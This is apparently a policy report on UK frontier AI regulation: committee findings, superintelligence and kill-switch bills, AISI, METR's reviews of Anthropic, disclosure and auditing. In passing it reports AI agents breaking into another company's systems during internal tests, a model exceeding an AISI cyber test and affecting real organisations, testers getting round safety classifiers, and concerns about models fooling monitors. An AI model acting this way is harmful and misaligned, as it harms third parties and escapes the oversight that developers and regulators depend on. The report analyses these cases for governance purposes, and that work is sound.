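The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for disciplinary action, and about cameras that recognise faces in public. An official can judge the risk of such systems from their purpose, but a frontier model can be used for anything from planning a holiday to attacking a hospital. If the Act sorted AI only by use, the cyber model might reach the public as a low-risk writing assistant. The Committee wants the tiers to cover models as well as systems, which would let Parliament classify a model by its abilities.

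### Defining acceptable risk

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report focused on frontier AI and listed ten gaps: undefined harms and risk thresholds, no statutory access to models, no independent check on safety claims, weak controls on internal use, no safety evidence before release, no compulsory incident reports, no power to halt deployment, weak safeguards for irreversible release, poor liability and redress, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

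The Committee put the definition of acceptable risk at the top of its list, and a regulator could hardly use a power to halt models without that definition. If the regulator halted a model because it seemed dangerous, the company would ask how much risk is acceptable, and the regulator would have no answer to give a court.

Britain already has such limits for industry. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most an industrial site may impose on a member of the public. It regards a chance below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. By comparison, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans at 10%, according to Dacombe. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about 1% a year, a hundred times the limit for an industrial site. But Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement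 about AI in general, and no test of a single model could confirm it.

A regulator would have to work with something closer to this rule, which compares the harm that a delay prevents with what the delay costs:

halt the release if p × H > C

Here p is how much the delay would reduce the chance of a disaster, H is the harm the disaster would do, and C is the cost of waiting. Suppose delaying the cyber model by a month would cost the public £50 million in lost benefits, and a wave of attacks on hospitals would do £10 billion of damage. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of those attacks by more than 0.5 percentage points.

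Security specialists can estimate p roughly, but they have no special authority over H, which depends on how much a death counts and whether a catastrophe deserves more weight than many small accidents. The Committee concluded that decisions about the risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. This is compatible with an independent regulator if ministers propose the limits, Parliament approves them, and the regulator applies them to each model.

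### Danger before release

A rule that covered only release would miss some of the most serious incidents of 2026. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems were still in internal tests. The Committee therefore included training, internal use and "enforceable containment" among the gaps it listed. Containment means keeping a model inside the computers where its developer intends it to run.

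Under a developer's own policy, the people who want to finish an experiment work for the same company as the people who check that the model is contained. A statutory rule could require the developer to meet a containment standard before giving a model access to tools or the internet, and let an inspector suspend the work if the developer did not comply. Such a rule needs a high threshold, because researchers test models constantly and a regulator that had to approve every test would soon have a long backlog of harmless ones.

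Internal use matters even if nothing escapes, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build a stronger one. The company may have been using a dangerous ability for months before it asks to release a model.

### The power to stop

No UK regulator has a power designed to stop a frontier model. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who pointed to sector-specific laws and very general emergency laws such as the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make emergency regulations under that Act only when a serious emergency has begun or is about to begin, and the regulations lapse within 30 days. They might help after an attack had started, but a model that did badly in its tests would hardly count as an emergency.

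Health and safety inspectors already have a similar power. An inspector who believes that an activity risks serious injury can serve a prohibition notice without waiting for an accident or a criminal trial, and the notice can take effect at once. The business may appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it.

Stopping an AI model can do more damage than stopping a faulty crane. If hospitals use the model to read scans, suddenly withdrawing it could harm patients. A sensible power would let the regulator block new uses, require extra safeguards or keep the service running for essential users while it investigates.

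### Releases that nobody can undo

The Committee wants stronger safeguards where a release is irreversible. It noted that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cost the public £10 million a day. If the developer can withdraw the model after ten days, the average loss is 0.05 × £10 million × 10, or £5 million. If the developer has published the parameters and copies stay in use for 1,000 days, the average loss is £500 million. The regulator could therefore reasonably let a company offer a model through its own servers but not publish the parameters, even though the test results are the same.

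This calculation leaves out the benefits of publication. Independent researchers can examine an open-weight model, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a foreign company. Those benefits are large for most models, so the stricter standard should apply only to models with dangerous abilities. A British regulator also cannot prevent a Chinese company from publishing a model in China.

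### Liability when something goes wrong

If nobody halts a dangerous model, the people it harms will need compensation, and existing law covers some cases. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* summarised the work of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that examined how English private law applies to harm from AI. An employer may be liable when its staff use AI badly, and so may a doctor or lawyer who relies on AI without reasonable skill and care. Product liability rules may sometimes apply even if nobody was at fault.

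The hospital's patients would find it harder to use these rules. They could sue the criminals, if anyone could identify them, but criminals rarely have the money to pay. They could sue the hospital, but it might show that it took reasonable care. A claim against the developer would be difficult because English courts seldom hold one party responsible for another's deliberate crime. The AI has no legal personality, so it cannot be sued.

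Contracts protect developers further. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that large technology companies are free to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, though these businesses are often weaker and less able to prevent harm. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Breese that only the developers and deployers of the agents behind the summer's cyber attacks could have changed the outcome.

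Stricter liability would encourage developers to take care and would compensate some victims. It works least well for the largest disasters, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would help up to a point, but no insurer could cover an attack that shut down much of the health service.

### Five approaches at once

The Committee proposed that the government combine five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It did not expect a single law to close all ten gaps.

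A general duty would cover dangers that Parliament had not foreseen. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" without listing every hazard. The weakness of such a duty for frontier AI is that nobody yet knows what a reasonable developer does, so courts might settle the question only after an accident. Targeted rules are clearer but go out of date.

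Criminal penalties for misuse would probably add the least, since breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime and many of those who do it are abroad. Digital rights would do much more for the jobseeker than for the hospital.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator that would oversee only the most advanced AI development and work from principles. A rule might require a developer to run six named cyber tests, while a principle might require it not to release a model without good evidence that the model is safe. If a company passed the six tests and released its model even though its staff had noticed a danger the tests didn't cover, it would have followed the rule but broken the principle.

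A regulator with this much discretion leaves developers unsure in advance whether their evidence is good enough. It may also treat companies unequally or become too close to them, especially when it deals with only a handful. Publishing the reasons for each decision would reduce both problems. Confining the regulator to frontier developers would spare start-ups the costs that Lord Young of Acton feared, and would let it hire people who understand frontier models. Another body would then have to deal with the jobseeker's problem.

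### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill

Sobel's bill goes further than either committee because it would ban a type of AI altogether. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule on 8 September 2026. He told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that such a system would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

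ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the danger it poses to the state, rather than by the usual standard of far exceeding human ability across most tasks. The ban covers an AI system that could seriously harm national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would allow a system that surpassed every mathematician but could threaten none of these bodies, though it might ban a much narrower system that could disable the army's communications.

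This definition avoids arguments about how to measure intelligence. But it contains no test or threshold, and developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. The draft deals with this by also restricting three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources, which must include computing power. Large suppliers would keep a register of whom they supply and report to the government.
- Skills, meaning the ability to carry out cyber attacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop high-risk technology such as biological weapons, with little human direction.
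- Accelerants, which must include automated AI research, where AI systems largely decide how to build better AI systems.

The draft would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, and work designed to improve a precursor skill would count as helping to develop it. If the London developer had trained its cyber model to break into computers on its own, its executives could therefore face prosecution long before they tried to release it. The draft says that an intention to produce benefits is no defence, so it would not help them to show that they wanted hospitals to use the model to repair their software.

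The restriction on automated research could affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. A company could avoid the restriction by having a person approve the objectives, designs and methods before each important stage. That approval would probably not be a real check if AI systems proposed hundreds of experiments a day and a manager approved them all.

An individual convicted of developing, deploying or operating superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model, its training data and related hardware, and normally their destruction.

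The draft includes two powers to halt work without a trial. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice if they reasonably believed that someone had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the work would risk contributing to superintelligence. The notice would have to specify a period, but the draft sets no maximum. An emergency direction would be available, even without a breach, if a dangerous skill had reached or was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. It could last up to six months, and to renew it the Home Secretary would have to review the evidence and give Parliament a statement of reasons.

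The emergency direction is the best-designed power in the draft, and it fits the cyber model well. The Home Secretary could block general release while hospitals repaired their software, but would first have to consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. Other parts of the draft need more work. For example, the penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, which places a duty on the minister and creates no offence.

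Sobel also argued for changing the cyber bill to let the government close data centres. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the power would apply if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the proposal defined superintelligence differently, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Closing a data centre could stop a model running there, but it would also cut off every other customer and leave copies elsewhere running.

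American politicians were considering similar powers. Governor Gavin Newsom of California recommended a power to halt dangerous releases (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on the most advanced development, and federal approval before deployment, with prison terms of up to 20 years (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

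Their definition includes any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Sobel's main definition is less open to this objection because it requires a threat to national security, but his restrictions on precursors are more open to it because existing models can already carry out cyber attacks.

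### Support, refusal and the second reading

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They came from several parties and included John McDonnell, on the Labour left, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister.

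Sobel conceded in an article for PoliticsHome that the bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but thought it would force the government to confront the threat. The draft would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban and hold at least two ministerial meetings a year on the subject. These duties matter more than the bill's domestic offences, because the offences would apply only to activity in the UK and most frontier developers train their models elsewhere.

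The government refused to back the bill. It was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The AI amendment that ministers added to the cyber bill in October may have been one of these measures, though it did not ban anything.

The Commons had listed the second reading of Sobel's bill for Friday 13 November, but MPs almost certainly did not debate it that day. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described the debate that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead on 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. It could not have been the first if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier.

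That would be normal for a Ten Minute Rule bill. When time runs out on a Friday, a clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can block any of them by shouting "object". Sobel could name another Friday, but without government support the bill could be blocked the same way.

### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reason for not legislating, given at the Labour Party conference in September 2026, was that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK.

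Narayan's legal argument starts from the fact that developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it copyrighted. Buyers told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material it owns or has a licence to use. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright therefore makes training in Britain expensive and legally risky but does not ban it.

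The courts have not settled the question either. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed to the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. The High Court then rejected a claim of secondary infringement because the model did not store copies of the pictures. Schmid knew of no leading case on training AI with copyright material.

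Even if Narayan were right about training, copyright would be a poor safety law. It would stop or allow a model based on whether its developer had paid for the data, regardless of whether the model was dangerous. A company could also train a model abroad and offer it to British customers, which is how most frontier models reach them now.

The argument that the UK has too few data centres is weaker because the government is trying to expand capacity. Narayan put capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and wanted much more by 2030. The government had estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need, so a shortage offers no dependable protection. Narayan had told Parliament in a written answer in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

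### Comparing the designs

The table sets the proposals side by side. A dash marks a point that the published summary of a proposal leaves open.

| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Sobel's bill (ControlAI's draft) | Data centre amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Designers, suppliers and users of AI, with duties that rise with risk | Mainly frontier developers | Anyone in the UK who works on superintelligence or its precursors | Data centres that host AI |
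| What triggers action | High risk to human rights, or a banned use | Harms and risk thresholds still to be defined | A suspected breach, or a dangerous skill that threatens national security | Catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security |
| Who decides | An independent statutory body | The government sets acceptable risk and answers to Parliament | The Home Secretary, who may delegate enforcement | The government |
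| What they can order | Prior approval for high-risk systems | Restrictions on deployment, or a halt | An end to an activity or to the use of a system | Closure of data centres and computer systems |
| Penalty | Sanctions of an unspecified size | — | Up to life in prison, or a fine of up to 10% of turnover or £18 million if greater | — |
| Appeal | — | — | No special appeal | — |

Sobel's draft is the most detailed, but its greatest weakness is that it leaves decisions to the Home Secretary, who is also responsible for the police and MI5, which might want to use the abilities that the bill restricts. The draft would let inspectors test a model without the company watching and withhold the detailed results from the company. It limits the use of that information to carrying out the Act and prosecuting offences, but the Home Secretary would have to enforce that limit on his or her own department.

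It also has no appeal clause. A company could still ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a minister acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. The judge would not normally ask whether the minister was right about the model. An appeal on the merits lets a tribunal reach its own view of the evidence.

Frontier models need something between the two. Judges know little about testing AI, and a developer with expensive lawyers could use a full rehearing to delay every decision. But a halt can cost a company billions of pounds, so someone outside the regulator should examine the evidence. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, where lawyers sit with economists and other specialists, is a possible template. An AI tribunal could include technical experts, hear sensitive evidence in private and leave the halt in force until it ruled.

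### What AISI should become

A new regulator would need people who can test frontier models, and most of those who do so for the British state work at AISI. Whether AISI should become the regulator is therefore partly a practical question. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed that AISI enforce a ban on superintelligence because it already has the technical expertise.

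AISI could not issue orders, because no Act gives it powers. Ministers could merge it or change its priorities without asking Parliament for a new law. They could also discourage it from publishing a result that embarrassed the government or an important investor.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and professor of engineering, has proposed a bill to make AISI an independent statutory body. Independence would make it harder for ministers to interfere, but would not by itself make developers cooperate. A statutory AISI with no right of access could have received the same treatment over Mythos 5.1. Parliament could also give AISI strong powers over developers while leaving it under a minister's control.

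The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that the former prime minister founded, argues that turning AISI into a regulator would damage its technical work. This is a serious concern. A developer's engineers may discuss a model's weaknesses freely with researchers who want to help fix them, but they are likely to say less to someone who may fine their employer, and the company's lawyers will want to attend the meetings. AISI might also lose researchers who joined to study models if they had to prepare evidence for tribunals instead.

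But the argument depends on voluntary cooperation continuing, and the Mythos 5.1 episode suggests it may not. A regulator with a legal right to test models would learn less from informal conversations with developers, but it would not need their permission.

The UK could keep both kinds of work by giving them to separate bodies, as it does in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash and does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. AISI could likewise remain a research body, and a separate regulator could decide what to do about its findings. The regulator would need a right to receive test results that show serious danger, because otherwise it could learn what AISI knew only with a company's permission. Developers would then speak to AISI somewhat less freely, but being able to act on the worst results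 is worth that loss.

### Independent of ministers, answerable to Parliament

If ministers can dismiss the regulator's head or cut its budget, they can influence its decisions without giving it an order. If nobody can do either, the regulator has the unchecked power that worried Pettit. Britain has dealt with this problem before in a field where ministers have an obvious interest in the result.

The Electoral Commission regulates money in politics, so it investigates the parties that form governments. Under a 2000 Act, the King appoints its commissioners at the request of the House of Commons, after the Speaker has agreed to the names and consulted party leaders. Commissioners serve terms of up to ten years, and the King can remove them only on limited grounds and at the request of the Commons. The Commission submits its budget to a committee of MPs chaired by the Speaker, rather than to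 a minister, and reports to Parliament every year.

The Commission can fine parties and campaigners, and can serve a stop notice that forbids an activity until the person has put things right. Anyone who receives either can appeal to a court. In 2018 the Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000 for breaking spending rules in the Brexit referendum, although Michael Gove, then a cabinet minister, had helped lead the campaign.

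An AI regulator could adopt most of these arrangements. The Commons could approve its board after a select committee had questioned the candidates, and a rule against recent or future jobs with developers would reduce the risk of capture. The regulator would need far more money than the Electoral Commission, because testing frontier models requires expensive chips and staff whom developers also want to hire. A compulsory levy on developers could pay for this, with MPs setting the total so that neither the companies nor the Treasury could underfund the regulator. Its annual report could list each model it halted, how long the halt lasted and whether a tribunal overturned it.

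The precedent also shows that a government with a majority can weaken such protections. In 2022 Parliament passed an Act that let ministers write a statement of priorities for the Electoral Commission, subject to approval by both Houses. The Act required the Commission to take the statement into account, and commissioners objected that this was incompatible with their independence.

Ministers will want some influence over the regulator's decisions on frontier AI, because they may have secret intelligence about an attack or be negotiating with the country where a developer is based. An Act could let them ask for an urgent halt, with the regulator deciding within a few days whether to continue it. It should not let them order the regulator to approve a model, because a minister under pressure from an investor or an ally could then release a model the regulator had stopped.

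## What developers must disclose and who can check it

A regulator can halt a dangerous model only if it knows about the danger, and the developer finds out first because its staff choose the tests and read the results. As of early December 2026, no UK law specifically required them to report those results to the state.

### From the laboratory to the public

Suppose that in March an engineer at the London developer discovers that a model in internal use can break into hospital software. The engineer tells a manager, who may think it was a fluke or record it as minor so that work can continue. The discovery may also go no further because nobody understands it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to keep a record of decisions like the manager's, because a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of choices and the important one may have come early.

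If the managers take the discovery seriously, they decide whether to tell AISI. They might report it at once, wait until shortly before release, or never mention it if they plan to use the model only internally.

AISI belongs to a government department, so ministers largely control what Parliament hears from it. Officials who appear before a select committee speak for ministers. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from AISI, which had arrived the day before and warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. He promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He could instead have withheld the letter.

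The public is the last to learn AISI's results. Anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but departments can refuse in order to protect national security, commercial interests or information they received in confidence. Refusing to disclose the hospital flaw might be right until hospitals had repaired their software.

Most people in this chain could give a respectable reason for not speaking up. But a patient who hears nothing cannot tell whether the developer found no danger, found one and hid it, or never looked for one.

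In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom gave a reason to expect companies to disclose such information without a law. If four developers' models have a 1, 2, 3 and 4% chance of causing a serious accident, and no developer publishes its figure, customers assume the average, 2.5%, for each. The developer of the safest model gains by publishing, and customers then assume 3% for the other three. That gives the developer of the 2% model a reason to publish, and then the developer of the 3% model. Customers rightly conclude that the remaining developer has the least safe model.

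Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company can hide a bad test result by staying silent if customers don't know whether it ran the test. A disclosure law therefore has to make developers run the tests and say that they have run them, even when the results stay secret.

### What AISI has seen and published

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models before release. Six months later, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had been unable to get access to some of those models. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

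Access then improved, and by June 2026 AISI had tested thirty-odd models. Lord Tarassenko told peers that when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few selected partners that spring, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing (Hansard). Anthropic and OpenAI also gave AISI and its American counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways round the classifiers, including some that worked on almost any request (Charnock et al.).

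AISI publishes only selected results. When the government set it up, it said the institute would withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The results it does publish can be uncomfortable for everyone involved. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported on a test that asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

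According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was its standard practice at the time, but has since stopped doing so. Anthropic published the assessment in October alongside an independent report.

The voluntary system was at its best here, because AISI disclosed a fault in an important partner's model and in its own methods. But an institute that needs a company's consent for the next test has a reason to soften its report on the last one. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. AISI also had no right to test Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic did not offer it access.

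### Promises to publish

Sixteen companies, including Google, also promised to inform the public directly when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to be open about how they managed risks and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing those risks, but they could withhold commercially sensitive or dangerous information.

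Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its promise. The signatories included Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary. Google had called the March version experimental and said it was keeping its commitments. TIME reported that Google had given AISI the model only after the public could use it.

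The signatories asked Google to define "deployment" in a common-sense way, set a timetable for future reports, and say which governments and outside testers had examined each model and when. The requests were sensible because the Seoul text set no deadline and assigned no one to settle disputes. Other companies also used definitions to avoid reporting. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

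Researchers have tried to measure how AI developers behave. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on public evidence that they had kept eight promises from 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade developers' safety practices for its AI Safety Index. An academic team compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index by asking a hundred yes-or-no questions about what each company discloses.

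| Study | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, August 2025 | 16 | OpenAI came first with 83%; the average was just over half |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 | Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind C, and the other five some kind of D |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 | The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 |

The transparency index fell partly because its questions got harder, so the drop doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive. Wang and colleagues found that the sixteen companies averaged 17% on the promise to protect model parameters from theft, and eleven scored zero. Some of those eleven may have had excellent security that they preferred not to describe. Researchers who rely on public evidence can't distinguish undisclosed security from a lack of security, but an inspector who could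 visit in confidence would know within a day.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, had that sort of access to Anthropic in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too badly framed to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because there was no public report that the model had automated a key field.

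The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Its section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developer did not intend, runs to about sixty pages. It includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

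Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR changed only minor points. A veto right does harm even when the company doesn't use it, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked other reviews.

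Anthropic then offered better terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive the employee-level access Amodei had promised in September. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six people from METR received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic gave up its veto over their risk analysis.

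METR published the first results on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free model access for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explained that Anthropic showed the team test scores for unreleased models, internal training data, and the date on which each model became available to most employees. Those dates show how long a model was in internal use before the public heard of it. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

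To estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, the team took a score that combines many benchmarks and compared how quickly it rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. After weighing this against the interviews and other internal evidence, most of the team settled on "about twice as fast". They guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

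Outsiders can check little of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

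The explanation is serious, because publishing a faster way to train models could make the race between developers worse. But a company could use the same explanation to withhold a fact that was merely embarrassing. METR had at least kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. A disclosure law should include the same right and let the regulator decide disputed redactions.

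METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible but gave readers the wrong impression.

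METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

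### A right of access before release

Anthropic chose to give METR access and could withdraw it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore put the lack of statutory access to models second among the ten gaps it identified.

Such a right would have to cover more than a few days with the finished product. AISI's tests show what a model can do, while METR's interviews and internal data showed how a company was using its models and how fast those models were changing. A regulator needs both kinds of evidence. It also needs to test a version without safeguards, since anyone who stole the parameters could remove the safeguards. The law would have to define release as the moment when outsiders can use the model, whatever the company calls it, or the argument over Gemini would be repeated in court.

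The Business Secretary's main objection is that developers might keep their best models out of Britain. Some developers have since made that less plausible. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment, though it does not ask Britain to make this a condition of sale. Both companies may have an American regulator in mind, but a company that has publicly asked for compulsory tests would find it awkward to leave a country for introducing them.

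Giving state testers access to models is also risky, as AISI's experience with Mythos 5 shows. An Act should hold them to the same containment standard as the developer. They could test the most sensitive models on the developer's own computers, so that there is no second copy to steal.

### Who pays the auditor

A regulator with a few hundred staff could not check every claim developers make, so it would need outside auditors. The third gap the Committee lists is the lack of independent verification. The Committee also hopes Britain can become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others.

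An assurance firm that depends on developers' fees has a reason to please them. Company auditors have the same conflict of interest. KPMG approved the accounts of the construction group Carillion before its collapse in 2018, and the audit regulator later fined KPMG £21 million for its failures. Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator are that it holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the two financial conditions more easily than the operational one, because an evaluator of frontier models cannot work without access to them.

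An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence on how to reduce the problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and remeasured some of the pollution to check their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

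The same method would work for AI models, though they are harder to measure than chimney emissions. British law already contains part of it. The Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to investigate a bank and charge the bank for the work. An AI regulator could do the same with developers, and recheck a sample of the auditors' results itself.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) raises a more basic objection, that talk of auditing and verifying is premature. Auditors of company accounts apply settled standards, but nobody has a settled method for telling whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks researchers can develop standards only if they can see the evidence. The objection is right that an auditor cannot yet certify that a model is safe. But an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, counted the survey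 answers correctly and gave the public the same account as its own staff, and METR found problems with the last two.

### Evidence that a model is safe

The fifth gap the Committee identifies is the absence of safety evidence before release. At present, AISI or a journalist has to show that a model is dangerous. Under a statutory duty, the developer would have to show that the model was acceptably safe before releasing it, much as a drug company does before selling a medicine.

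Charnock and colleagues have drawn up questions that a developer could answer about the models it uses internally. They ask what tasks the models perform and whether the models work for minutes, hours or days without a person steering them. They also ask how much of what the models change in the training system a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. A regulator would have learned more about the summer's break-ins from the answers than from a general statement that the company takes safety seriously.

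Any such duty encourages box-ticking, because a company can cover every heading in the regulations with hundreds of pages that prove very little. The length of Anthropic's August report did not make METR confident in it. Rosenbacke and colleagues usefully suggest that anyone who says a system is safe should also say what would show it to be unsafe. For the cyber model, the developer might state in advance that it would withhold general release if outside testers broke into more than one of twenty simulated hospitals. A regulator could then check the test result against that commitment.

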